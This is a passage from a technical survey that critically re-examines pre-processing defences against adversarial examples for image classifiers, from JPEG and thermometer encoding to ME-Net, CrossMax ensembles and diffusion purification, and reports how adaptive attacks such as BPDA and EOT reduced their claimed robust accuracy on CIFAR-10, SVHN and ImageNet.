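Guo and colleagues tested these filters mainly in the grey-box setting, using FGSM, an iterated version of it, and two attacks that search for a small $\ell_2$ change. The undefended classifier got 76% of clean images right and failed on nearly all the adversarial ones. Applying the filters only at test time raised accuracy on adversarial images to 40–60% with cropping and 30–40% with total variance minimisation or quilting. Training the classifier on transformed images worked better, and the best defence then stopped 60% of strong grey-box attacks and 90% of strong black-box ones.

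In 2018, Athalye and colleagues defeated the two strongest filters, which Guo and colleagues had expected to resist informed attackers too because both are random and neither has a usable derivative. They attacked rounding and JPEG using BPDA with the identity as the stand-in, cropping using EOT, and total variance minimisation and quilting using both techniques together. Accuracy with the strongest defence fell to 0% at the smallest budget Guo and colleagues had considered. The attack also succeeded every time in producing a wrong class chosen in advance, which is harder than causing just any error. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that quilting may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how it works.

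Both teams ran these tests on ImageNet, so neither result gives a robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 or SVHN. The filters would probably also damage small images more, because replacing a patch of 5 by 5 pixels removes about 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image but only 0.05% of the 224-by-224 images that Guo and colleagues used.

There is no obvious reason for the filters to be more robust on small images. BPDA with the identity only requires the filter's output to resemble its input, which does not depend on image size. BPDA also worked against PixelDefend on CIFAR-10. This is an argument by analogy, though, so a direct test of JPEG or quilting could give a somewhat different figure.

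### Thermometer encoding

Thermometer encoding targets the near-linearity of a network's loss, which FGSM exploits. Buckman et al. (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, set out to break this linearity by replacing each pixel value $x$ with a row of $l$ bits:

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x > k/l\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each bit has its own weights in the network's first layer, so the response need not be proportional to the pixel's brightness. The encoding is not really a filter because, as *Thermometer Encoding* points out, 256 levels would preserve all the information in an ordinary image. The experiments used 16 levels.

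PGD cannot follow a gradient through these jumps, so Buckman et al. designed an attack called logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). For each pixel, it searches over blends of the levels that the attacker could reach within the budget. It adjusts the blends by gradient ascent, gradually sharpens them, and then assigns each pixel a single level. Buckman et al. also used LS-PGA for adversarial training. Their main result on CIFAR-10 was 79.16% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), compared with 50.00% for the best earlier adversarially trained network.

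*Thermometer Encoding* used the same seven-step attack, with the same settings, for training and testing, so the test showed only that the network had learned to resist that attack. Adversarial images transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced accuracy to 67%. This black-box attack reduced accuracy more than the white-box attack did, which suggests gradient masking.

Athalye and colleagues replaced LS-PGA with BPDA. On the backward pass, they used

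$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x-k/l,\,0),\,1\big),$$

which stays at zero up to the threshold and then rises steadily. Its slope is 1 for every threshold that the pixel has passed, so the attacker obtains a gradient for the pixel by adding the gradients for the bits that are on. A thermometer network without adversarial training had kept 50% accuracy under LS-PGA. Under BPDA it kept 1% at a budget of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031, no better than a standard network.

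The encoding probably gives so little protection because its levels are closely spaced. With 16 levels, the thresholds are 0.0625 apart, and a budget of 0.031 lets an attacker move a pixel value by almost half that distance in either direction. If pixel values are spread evenly, more than nine in ten lie close enough to a threshold for the attacker to flip a bit. LS-PGA probably failed because it took its gradients at blends of levels, which the network never receives as real inputs, and because it took so few steps.

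Adversarial training worked less well with thermometer encoding than without it. Athalye and colleagues reproduced the encoded network's accuracy of about 80% under LS-PGA, then reduced it to 30% with BPDA. A network adversarially trained without the encoding kept 47% in their tests. They attribute the difference to the attack used in training. The encoding made strong adversarial examples harder to find during training, and a network trained against weak ones does not learn to resist strong ones.

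Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, attacked the same adversarially trained network without using its weights or knowing about the encoding. Their attacker sees only the network's score for each class. The attacker adds random noise of various strengths to the target images, records the scores, trains ordinary networks to reproduce them, and attacks those copies. With four copies, this fooled the defended network on all 100 images tried. However, the changes had an average $\ell_2$ length of 2.79, and the usual 8/255 budget allows at most 1.74. The experiment shows that hiding the gradient does not stop an attacker who can see the scores, but it does not measure robust accuracy at that budget.

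On SVHN, the published evidence is much weaker. *Thermometer Encoding* used a budget of 0.047 (about 12/255) and ten attack steps. A replication by Rakin, He and colleagues, whose own defence is discussed next, measured accuracy under LS-PGA at 48.02% for the encoding alone and 95.02% for the encoding with adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues attacked only the CIFAR-10 version, and no adaptive attack on the SVHN version appears to have been published.

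The 95.02% on SVHN is very hard to believe, because adversarial training with synthetic images reaches only 64.01% under AutoAttack, even at a budget a third smaller. The corresponding CIFAR-10 figure fell by 50 points under a proper attack, and nothing about SVHN suggests that its figure would hold up better.

### Keeping the filter secret

Rakin, He and colleagues (2018), in *Blind Pre-Processing*, accepted that Athalye and colleagues could defeat any defence that masks gradients if the attacker knows how the defence works. They therefore put an extra layer in front of a thermometer encoder and proposed to hide this layer from attackers in hardware, using logic gates whose layout looks the same whatever they compute. The layer would work only with a secret key.

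The full version of the layer applies $\tanh$ to every pixel value, then shifts and scales the results so that each batch of images has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The encoder then rounds the values to 15 levels. Rakin and colleagues hoped that the non-linearity of $\tanh$ would spread pixel values out and make small changes matter less. But between 0 and 1, $\tanh$ is a smooth curve whose slope falls only from 1 to 0.42. It compresses the picture along with the adversarial change, and the network can learn to compensate.

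On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the normalisation step lowered clean accuracy so much that Rakin and colleagues recommended $\tanh$ alone. The table gives their results under LS-PGA, with seven steps at 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and ten steps at 0.047 on SVHN.

| Training and front end | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 attacked | SVHN clean | SVHN attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, none | 93.72% | 4.10% | 95.1% | 6.99% |
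| Standard, thermometer | 90.42% | 43.5% | 96.96% | 48.02% |
| Standard, $\tanh$ and thermometer | 90.36% | 46.14% | 96.56% | 49.39% |
| Adversarial, thermometer | 90.18% | 83.6% | 97.18% | 95.02% |
| Adversarial, $\tanh$ and thermometer | 89.52% | 86.61% | 96.11% | 95.06% |

The paper presents the method as a way to eliminate adversarial training, but claims to have done so only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, accuracy under attack stays below 50% without adversarial training. The hidden layer improves on the thermometer encoding alone by one to three points in three of the four comparisons, and by almost nothing in the other. Nearly all of the apparent robustness therefore comes from adversarial training and from an encoding that BPDA had already broken on CIFAR-10.

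The attack was weak even against an undefended network, leaving 4.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget where AutoAttack leaves a standard network with 0.0%. More seriously, when the adversarially trained network used normalisation instead of $\tanh$, its accuracy rose under attack, from 53.61% to 75% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.50% to 93.48% on SVHN. A sound attack cannot raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. One likely cause is that the network had learned the statistics of adversarial batches during training and performed poorly on clean ones.

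Keeping the pre-processing secret would not offer much protection either. Rakin and colleagues allow the attacker to see the network's weights and the training data before and after pre-processing. Since $\tanh$ treats every pixel separately, the attacker could plot the values before and after, recover the curve as precisely as the rounding allows, and build a working copy of the layer without access to the hardware. Nobody appears to have published such an attack, so the network's accuracy against it is unknown.

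### JPEG and dithering in 2026

Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) returned to fixed filters in *Dithering Defense* because many applications now share one large pre-trained vision model, and adversarial training of such a model takes a lot of computation. Their main tests use DINOv2, one such model, on PascalVOC photographs with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 3/255. They did not test multi-level dithering on CIFAR-10 or SVHN.

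Dithering rounds each pixel value and passes the rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. Suppose the filter uses the levels 0, 0.5 and 1, and a row of pixels has the value 0.30. The first pixel rounds to 0.5, which is 0.20 too bright. Floyd–Steinberg, the standard method, subtracts 7/16 of this error from the next pixel on the right and spreads the rest over three pixels in the row below. The next pixel drops to about 0.21 and rounds to 0. A grey area becomes a fine mixture of dark and light dots whose average is still about 0.30. Belousov and colleagues apply this to each colour channel and often blur the result to smooth out the dots.

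They first ran three attacks on the unfiltered model, with the attacker unaware of any filter. The attacks were PGD, a version of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each gradient over to the next step, and the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA). SIA makes several copies of the image, randomly alters blocks of each, for example by resizing or rotating them, and averages the gradients. This makes its adversarial images more likely to still fool the model after filtering.

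| Filter | Clean | PGD | PGD with momentum | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.89% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| JPEG | 94.63% | 52.69% | 16.38% | 2.75% |
| Rounding to three levels | 85.85% | 80.08% | 77.72% | 65.66% |
| Blur | 90.83% | 88.60% | 86.24% | 69.72% |
| Dithering to three levels | 91.74% | 87.81% | 85.19% | 75.23% |
| Dithering to three levels, then blur | 90.83% | 88.99% | 88.07% | 79.55% |

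JPEG halves the success of plain PGD, but a more transferable attack gets past it even if the attacker doesn't know about the filter. Dithering does much better, and beats plain rounding on both clean and attacked images. Under PGD, however, the blur alone does nearly as well as the full combination.

To test an attacker who knows the defence, Belousov and colleagues modified SIA to round the image during the search and to treat the rounding as the identity when computing gradients, as in BPDA. They tried ten settings and reported the lowest accuracy. With dithering and blur, accuracy fell only from 79.55% to 77.33%, which they take as evidence of robustness to adaptive attacks.

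The evidence is weaker than it looks. As described, the informed attack leaves out the blur, although a blur is easy to differentiate. Blur alone kept 67.37% accuracy under the same attack, and PGD through the blur would probably reduce that a great deal. The attack also became less effective as it matched the defence more closely. When it rounded to three levels at every step, accuracy was 89.91%, ten points higher than against an attacker who ignored the filter. Belousov and colleagues say that constant rounding restricts the search too much. That may be right, but the result is also a sign that the attack was poorly adapted to the defence.

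A simpler attack might work better. Dithering preserves the average brightness of each small area, so dithering and then blurring an image gives nearly the same result as blurring alone. An attacker could run both steps on the forward pass and use only the blur's gradient on the backward pass. Until somebody tries this, 77.33% is a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, measured at less than half the usual budget.

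It is also unclear how well the method would work on small images. The blur window is nine pixels wide, more than a quarter of the width of a CIFAR-10 image, so it would remove far more of the content. Belousov and colleagues report that earlier dithering studies used CIFAR-10, but only in greyscale, with two levels and a small network trained on dithered images. Those studies did not include attacks designed to survive a filter.

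### Claims and surviving accuracy

In the table below, a dash means that no published figure is known. The SVHN claims for thermometer encoding come from the replication by Rakin and colleagues.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Claimed accuracy under attack | Strongest later attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best filter of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | About 60%, grey-box | BPDA with EOT | 0% |
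| JPEG, total variance minimisation, quilting | CIFAR-10 | – | – | – |
| JPEG, total variance minimisation, quilting | SVHN | – | – | – |
| Thermometer | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | BPDA | 0% |
| Thermometer, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 79.16% | BPDA | 30% |
| Thermometer | SVHN, 0.047 | 48.02% | – | – |
| Thermometer, adversarial training | SVHN, 0.047 | 95.02% | – | – |
| Hidden $\tanh$ layer | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46.14% | – | – |
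| Hidden $\tanh$ layer, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 86.61% | – | – |
| Hidden $\tanh$ layer | SVHN, 0.047 | 49.39% | – | – |
| Hidden $\tanh$ layer, adversarial training | SVHN, 0.047 | 95.06% | – | – |
| Three-level dithering and blur | PascalVOC, 3/255 | 79.55%, grey-box | Informed SIA, same study | 77.33% |
| Multi-level colour dithering | CIFAR-10 | – | – | – |
| Multi-level colour dithering | SVHN | – | – | – |

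## Do random noise, masking and rescaling hold?

A fixed filter changes an image the same way every time, so an attacker can plan around it. Random pre-processing makes the change unpredictable, for example by rotating or resizing each image by a random amount, adding noise, or deleting some of its pixels. However, a white-box attacker can use expectation over transformation (EOT) to average over the possible versions.

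When the randomness is mild, the attacker may not need EOT. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested a defence that rotates each photograph by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. PGD with 50 steps and one random draw per step fooled the classifier every time. They also repeated published attacks on five randomised defences without the averaging, and each attack still succeeded on at least 96% of images. The original attack on one of these defences, which resizes the image at random, computed 30,000 gradients per image, but 200 were enough.

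PGD still works because each step uses a fresh random draw, so the errors partly cancel out over many small steps. Averaging several draws per step starts to help when the randomness is heavier. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise to ImageNet photographs, with a standard deviation of half the range of pixel values, and tried to make the classifier output a wrong class chosen in advance. PGD succeeded on 34.8% of images with 1,000 steps of one draw each, and on 40.3% with 100 steps of ten draws each, which take the same computation.

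### ME-Net: rebuilding an image from a fraction of its pixels

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) proposed in *ME-Net* to delete many of an image's pixel values at random and rebuild the image from the rest. They reasoned that an adversarial change depends on a precise arrangement of small local adjustments, which random deletion breaks up. The main shapes in an image are more redundant, so an algorithm can recover them.

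ME-Net processes images using matrix estimation, which recommendation systems use to guess how somebody would rate a film they have not seen. Matrix estimation relies on the matrix having low rank. For example, if the first row of a matrix is 0.2 and 0.4, and the second row is a multiple of it that starts with 0.3, the missing last value must be 0.6.

1. Place the red, green and blue channels side by side to make a matrix $X$ with 32 rows and 96 columns.
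2. Keep each entry with probability $p$ and set the rest to zero.
3. Find a low-rank matrix that agrees with the surviving entries.
4. Give that matrix to the classifier as the image.

For the third step, Yang and colleagues usually solve

$$\min_{\hat M}\;\|\hat M\|_* \quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat M_{ij}\approx X_{ij}\ \text{for every surviving entry.}$$

The nuclear norm, $\|\hat M\|_*$, is the sum of the matrix's singular values, each of which measures how strongly one simple pattern contributes to the matrix. Making the sum small tends to remove the weak patterns. Universal singular value thresholding (USVT), an alternative that needs less computation, splits the masked matrix into its patterns and discards the weak ones directly.

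Yang and colleagues trained the classifier on ten masked and rebuilt copies of every training image, with $p$ spread over a range such as 0.4 to 0.6. At test time they used a single random mask with the average $p$. For the version with adversarial training, they generated the training examples with seven steps of PGD, using BPDA to approximate gradients through the rebuilding step.

The table shows their white-box results for ResNet-18 at a budget of 8/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD with BPDA. The attack took 100 steps in the first column of results and 1,000 in the others.

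| Share of values kept | CIFAR-10, standard training | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | SVHN, standard training | SVHN, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no ME-Net) | 93.4% / 0.0% | 79.4% / 45.0% | – | 87.4% / 47.1% |
| 80–100% | 94.9% / 23.5% | 85.5% / 47.4% | 96.0% / 7.2% | 93.5% / 34.3% |
| 60–80% | 92.1% / 35.1% | 84.8% / 49.6% | 95.5% / 15.9% | 92.6% / 46.5% |
| 40–60% | 89.2% / 41.6% | 84.0% / 52.8% | 94.0% / 25.8% | 91.2% / 61.7% |
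| 20–40% | – | – | 88.3% / 43.4% | 87.6% / 69.4% |

With 1,000 attack steps, the best CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training kept 40.8% accuracy, far more than earlier pre-processing defences kept under BPDA. Yang and colleagues also tested total variance minimisation on CIFAR-10, and it kept only 0.4%.

Keeping fewer values makes the network more robust but less accurate on clean images, so the best clean and best robust figures come from different networks. One table in the paper obscures this by listing 94.8% clean accuracy and 52.8% white-box accuracy in the same row. According to the appendix, the first figure comes from a network without adversarial training, and the second comes from an adversarially trained network with a clean accuracy of about 85%.

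ME-Net's CIFAR-10 lead over plain adversarial training also shrank, from eight points to three, when Yang and colleagues repeated the attack with 50 random restarts of 100 steps each. ME-Net kept 44.8% accuracy and adversarial training alone kept 41.7%. This test is somewhat harsh on a randomised defence, because the attack counts as successful if one unlucky mask causes an error in any of the 50 attempts.

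### Why SVHN gained more

With adversarial training, ME-Net's best setting added 22 points on SVHN and eight on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the images' rank. They counted how many singular values each image needs to reach 90% of its energy, which normally means the sum of its squared pixel values. Most images in both datasets need fewer than five, and SVHN images need fewer than CIFAR-10 images.

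This measurement supports the idea that a digit has a simpler structure than a frog, but it is crude because it counts overall brightness as energy. If an image's pixel values average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, a plain grey rectangle accounts for 80% of the energy. The few patterns that reach 90% may therefore leave out much of what identifies the object.

Low rank seems to explain why SVHN tolerates heavy masking. A network trained on images with about half their values deleted lost one point of clean accuracy on SVHN, compared with four on CIFAR-10. Low rank explains the robustness less well. Without adversarial training, SVHN networks were less robust than CIFAR-10 networks at every mask setting that Yang and colleagues tried on both. With adversarial training, light masking reduced SVHN accuracy under attack from 47.1% to 34.3%. The large gain appeared only when ME-Net deleted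 half the values or more.

Heavy masking also makes each gradient noisier, so part of the gain may come from a weaker attack. Yang and colleagues used one mask per step, and their best setting on SVHN deletes about 70% of the values each time.

### What averaging did to ME-Net

The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* suggested testing ME-Net against BPDA combined with averaging over the masks, and Tramèr and colleagues did so on CIFAR-10. Their reproduction of the original kind of attack left the USVT version with 35% accuracy under standard training and 50% under adversarial training. Averaging the gradient over 40 random masks at each step reduced these figures to 15% and 32%. The averaged attack left a nuclear-norm network with 13% accuracy under standard training.

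Adversarial training alone gives the same architecture more than 40% accuracy under attack, so adding ME-Net made the adversarially trained network less robust. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that the attack used in training was too weak to find the worst-case images. The same problem probably explains why thermometer encoding weakened adversarial training.

Yang and colleagues had tried two adaptive attacks. One attacked the rebuilt image and applied the change to the original, and the other restricted the change to the image's strongest patterns. Neither did better than plain BPDA, and accuracy was 64.9% under the second, compared with 40.8% under plain BPDA. This suggests that the adaptations were poor because neither dealt with the randomness.

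The USVT version did little rebuilding. On CIFAR-10, its output was roughly the same as the masked image, so the network was mostly learning to classify images with missing pixels. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the pre-processing and attacked the classifier directly, they could not get its accuracy below 10%, whereas an ordinary network's accuracy falls to zero. Training on damaged images had apparently made the network itself slightly robust, and masking at test time added only about five points.

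That team did not attack the CIFAR-10 network behind the 52.8% claim, which combined nuclear-norm rebuilding with adversarial training. They estimated that training such a network would take around ten CPU years, because rebuilding takes about a second per image.

Their re-evaluation did not cover SVHN either, so it leaves the 69.4% figure untested. There is good reason to doubt that figure, because it is five points higher than adversarial training with synthetic images achieves under AutoAttack and comes from an attack that did not average. If averaging lowered the SVHN network's accuracy by 18 points, as it did for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, about 51% would remain, close to the 47.1% for adversarial training alone. This is only a guess, since the heavier masks on SVHN could make the drop larger or smaller.

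### Ensemble Everything Everywhere: several resolutions at once

The defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) is inspired by human eyes, which make constant small movements and see most of the visual field at low resolution. It makes four versions of each image, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It shrinks the image to each size, adds noise, enlarges it again and adds more noise. It also shifts each version by up to three pixels and slightly alters its contrast and colour. The classifier receives the four colour images together as a stack of 12 channels.

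The second part of the defence uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small classifier on the output of each layer and found that an attack on the final prediction mostly fooled the last few layers. If the attack made the network call a dog a car, the middle layers still tended to recognise a dog. The defence therefore combines the layers' predictions, using a rule called CrossMax:

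1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives the class.
3. For each class, take the third-highest score across the layers. The class with the highest result wins.

An example with three layers shows why this method resists one badly fooled layer. Suppose the layers give "dog" and "car" scores of (5, 2), (4, 3) and (1, 20), and the method uses each class's second-highest score instead of its third. A simple average would choose "car" because of the third layer's score of 20. After the first subtraction, the scores are (0, −3), (0, −1) and (−19, 0). The second subtraction changes nothing because each class's maximum is 0. The second-highest scores are then 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car", so the method chooses "dog".

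The rule also hinders the attacker in a less useful way. The result for each class depends on very few layers at a time, and a small step can change which layer is selected, so the gradient carries little information about most of the network.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan fine-tuned a large ImageNet-pretrained network on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. An ensemble of three such networks kept 71.88% accuracy under the randomised version of AutoAttack, close to the best adversarially trained networks. With light adversarial training, the ensemble kept 78.13%, which would have beaten the record. Both figures come from 128 images, so the margin of error is seven or eight points, larger than the claimed lead over the record.

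These headline figures also measure accuracy when the finished adversarial images are fed back through the randomised network. Accuracy during the attack was lower. A smaller network trained from scratch scored 44.53% during the attack and 64.06% afterwards. Presumably many images fooled the network on one random draw but not on the next. A stronger attack would push such images further past the decision boundary.

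Zhang and colleagues built that attack. They used the published code to train a CIFAR-10 version without adversarial training, then tested it on 100 images. The table shows its accuracy as the attacks improved. The figures are from their corrected report, written after they fixed a bug that had let perturbations exceed the budget.

| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
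| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers, transferred to the defence | 32.6% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% |
| The same, with more draws and a different loss | 11.3% |
| APGD on the copy, with EOT and 1,000 steps | 13.8% |
| Best of the PGD and APGD attacks | 10.9% |

The largest single drop came from replacing CrossMax with an average during the search, which shows that the combination rule was masking gradients, although Fort and Lakshminarayanan had concluded that it very probably was not. Plots of the loss surface confirmed that randomness was also a problem. They were full of spikes, which mostly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues fixed the random draws or averaged over them.

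The APGD attack also let the perturbation reach three times the budget early in the search, then reduced the limit in stages. The larger early limit helps the attack get past small obstacles near the original image, and it is legitimate because the finished images stay within 8/255.

The final figure comes from 100 images, so its sampling error is about three points, which is small compared with the 51-point fall. A more important limitation is that Zhang and colleagues could not attack the networks behind the 71.88% and 78.13% claims, because nobody had released them. Both networks use the same combination rule and kind of randomness, so there is little reason to expect the 71.88% network to withstand attack. The 78.13% network would probably keep whatever robustness its adversarial training provides.

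### Noise followed by a filter

The most recent attempt is much simpler. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, added Gaussian noise to each image and then smoothed it, both in training and at test time. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.18, or about 46 of the 256 pixel levels, nearly six times the largest change the attacker may make. The bilateral filter replaces the value $x_p$ of each pixel with

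$$\hat x_p = \frac{1}{W_p}\sum_q x_q\,G_s(\|p-q\|)\,G_r(|x_p-x_q|),$$

where $q$ runs over neighbouring pixels, $G_s$ and $G_r$ are bell-shaped curves, and $W_p$ makes the weights add up to 1. A neighbour counts for less if it is further away or has a different colour. The filter therefore smooths plain areas without blurring sharp edges, because pixels on the far side of an edge have little weight.

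Stalder and colleagues mainly use this step with adversarially trained networks, but also test it on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training. The PGD column shows results under a ten-step attack with automatic step sizes and a budget of 0.03, slightly below 8/255.

| Defence | Clean | PGD | EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter, ten passes | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
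| Noise, then filter, ten passes | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Filter, ten passes, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% |
| Noise, then filter, 50 passes at test time | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| JPEG compression | 70.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Fast adversarial training, no pre-processing | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

The combination raised accuracy under PGD from 0.2% to 36.5%, but only to 18.9% under EOT. Stalder and colleagues also report 30.8% under EOT for their best setting, which differs in using 50 filter passes at test time. Both networks were trained with ten passes.

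It is unclear how much of that extra 12 points is real robustness. Stalder and colleagues found that repeating the filter helped against FGSM but not noticeably against random noise, so more passes may be disrupting the gradient more than they are cleaning the image. They suspect that the filter causes some gradient masking.

The EOT attack was light in any case, with 50 steps and only two draws averaged at each, against noise much larger than the perturbation. In the earlier example, where the standard deviation of a pixel's gradient was five times its mean, two draws would give the correct sign 61% of the time, barely better than the 58% for one draw. The real ratio for this network is unknown, but an attack with many more draws could reduce both the 18.9% and the 30.8% considerably.

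The base network, a compact EfficientNet-B0, is also weak. It classifies only 74.5% of clean images correctly, about 20 points less than a good standard CIFAR-10 classifier, so it is hard to predict how the same noise would affect a better network. Stalder and colleagues did not test SVHN.

Even on these terms, adversarial training did better. The fast version in the last row uses one attack step per training image instead of the usual ten, so it takes much less compute. It beat the best pre-processing setting by 3.6 points on clean images and 9.5 points under EOT. Pre-processing did better against some $\ell_2$ attacks, which the adversarial training had not covered.

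### The geometric case for combining noise and filters

Stalder and colleagues describe the gain from combining noise and filtering as supralinear, and explain it with an argument about the shape of the region that contains adversarial examples. Under PGD, noise and filtering separately added a total of 26.1 points, but together they added 36.2.

Consider the ball of permitted images around a clean image $x$, and the part of it where the classifier disagrees with a person. Call the size of that part the adversarial volume. An ideal filter $\varphi$ leaves $x$ alone and shrinks any deviation from it, so that

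$$\varphi(x+a)\approx x+J_\varphi a,$$

where the eigenvalues of $J_\varphi$ lie between 0 and 1. If the filter halves every deviation, the attacker has to make a change twice as large to reach the same point. Adversarial examples near the edge of the ball are then out of reach, while those close to $x$ still work. With a fixed adversarial volume, the worst shape for the filter is a long, thin filament that reaches towards $x$.

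Noise has the opposite weakness. It will probably move the attacked image out of the adversarial region if that region is a thin filament, but may well leave it inside if the region is a compact ball around the image. An attack that beats both defences needs a region that is thick and close to $x$, which takes more volume.

The argument gives a plausible reason for using both steps, but it is far from a guarantee. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that every real filter changes clean images. An attacker can also favour directions that the filter barely shrinks. For example, a gradual brightening across a plain area would pass through a bilateral filter almost unchanged.

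The scale of the noise is another difficulty. Over 3,072 values, its typical $\ell_2$ length is about 9.9, while a perturbation of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74. Before filtering, nearly every noisy image therefore lies far outside the ball used to define adversarial volume in the theory. The classifier's behaviour inside that ball is weak evidence of how it treats those images.

The supralinear gain is also weak evidence for the theory. The filter alone added less than a point under PGD, but accuracy was so close to zero that even a helpful filter might have shown little effect. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, where each step worked fairly well alone, the combination added 57.2 points, slightly less than the 58.9 points from adding the separate gains. On a ten-class set of larger photographs, noise alone did about as well as noise with filtering.

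### Does learning to tolerate randomness remove the protection?

Heavy randomness lowers accuracy on clean images, so developers train the classifier on randomised images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training undoes the defence, because if a classifier gives the same answer for every random version of an image, the randomness doesn't make it harder to attack.

They prove a version of this for a simple problem. Inputs are single numbers from two classes, normally distributed around −1 and +1 with standard deviation 1, and the classifier checks whether the number is positive. The defence adds normally distributed noise with mean 1, which shifts the data as well as blurring it. Retraining compensates for the shift by moving the threshold from 0 to 1. The defender can then remove the remaining effect of the noise by taking a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input.

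For a perturbation budget of 0.5 and noise with standard deviation 1, their formulas give the following figures.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Still correct under attack, of inputs correct at first | Correct under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

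Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the third column, which rises when the defender adds noise, then falls back to its starting value as the classifier learns to tolerate the noise. The apparent gain comes from the classifier making more mistakes on clean inputs, which leaves fewer correct answers for the attacker to overturn. The last column, which matches the usual definition of robust accuracy, drops as soon as noise is added and at best returns to 69.1%.

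The same pattern appeared in real networks. Gao and colleagues used a ten-class subset of ImageNet to test a defence that applies up to six random transformations in a row. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, and the attacks then succeeded nearly every time. With strong Gaussian noise, making the network predict a chosen wrong class was almost impossible before fine-tuning and much easier afterwards.

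ME-Net fits this argument well in one respect. Its network was trained on ten masked versions of every training image, and masking at test time added only about five points to the bare classifier's result. But the bare classifier still kept 10%, which the argument does not predict. In the simple problem, training with noise cannot improve the threshold at 0 because it is already the best possible. An image classifier's decision boundary is far from ideal, and training on damaged images may smooth out some of its flaws. Randomness would then act as a mild form of robust training, and its benefit would remain after the defender switched it off.

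The noise experiment could be another example. Stalder and colleagues trained their network on noisy images, and noise alone still gave 12.0% accuracy under EOT. Some of that accuracy may come from real robustness in the network's weights, and some from the weakness of the attack. Attacking the same network with the noise switched off would help separate the two, but they do not report that test for CIFAR-10.

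The argument explains only part of why Ensemble Everything Everywhere failed. The network had learned to classify noisy, shifted copies, so the randomness should have given little lasting protection, and the 10.9% result is consistent with that. However, much of the original 61.8% came from CrossMax masking gradients, which is unrelated to noise tolerance.

Gao and colleagues see a use for random pre-processing against attackers who know little about the transformation and can make only a few queries. The randomness makes each query less informative, so the attacker needs more queries. With enough of them, the attacker may still work out the transformation and average over it, unless the defender keeps changing the range of random choices.

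## Does cleaning the image with a diffusion model hold?

A diffusion model turns noise into pictures, so it can also clean up a noisy photograph, which makes it a natural replacement for the simple filters used to smooth an image after adding noise. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used this idea to build DiffPure, a defence that works with an ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-10 they reported higher robust accuracy than the adversarially trained networks they compared it with. Better attacks have since lowered that accuracy by about 25 points.

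### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure first mixes the attacked image $x_a$ with random noise $\eta$, which has a standard deviation of 1 in every value:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\eta, \qquad \alpha(t)=e^{-\int_0^{t}\beta(s)\,ds}.$$

Time runs from 0, the original image, to 1, pure noise, and $\beta(t)$ controls how quickly noise is added. Nie and colleagues stop adding noise at $t^*=0.1$ for the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget on CIFAR-10. With the standard schedule, in which $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 20, the noise at that point has a standard deviation of about 43 pixel levels out of 256, more than five times the largest change the attacker may make. Stalder and colleagues added almost the same amount of noise before applying their bilateral filter.

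The reverse process then runs time backwards from $t^*$ to 0 in small steps:

$$d\hat x = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\big[\hat x + 2\,s_\theta(\hat x,t)\big]\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar w .$$

Here $s_\theta$ is a neural network trained to estimate which small change would make a noisy image more probable, given how real photographs look at that noise level. The last term adds a little fresh noise at every step. The original DiffPure takes 100 steps, and the classifier then labels the result.

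With too little noise, the adversarial change survives. With too much, the model loses the content of the photograph and may invent a different object. Nie and colleagues give two theoretical results about this choice. The first shows that the statistical distance between noisy clean images and noisy attacked images never grows as more noise is added. The second bounds the distance between the clean image $x$ and the purified image $\hat x(0)$. With high probability,

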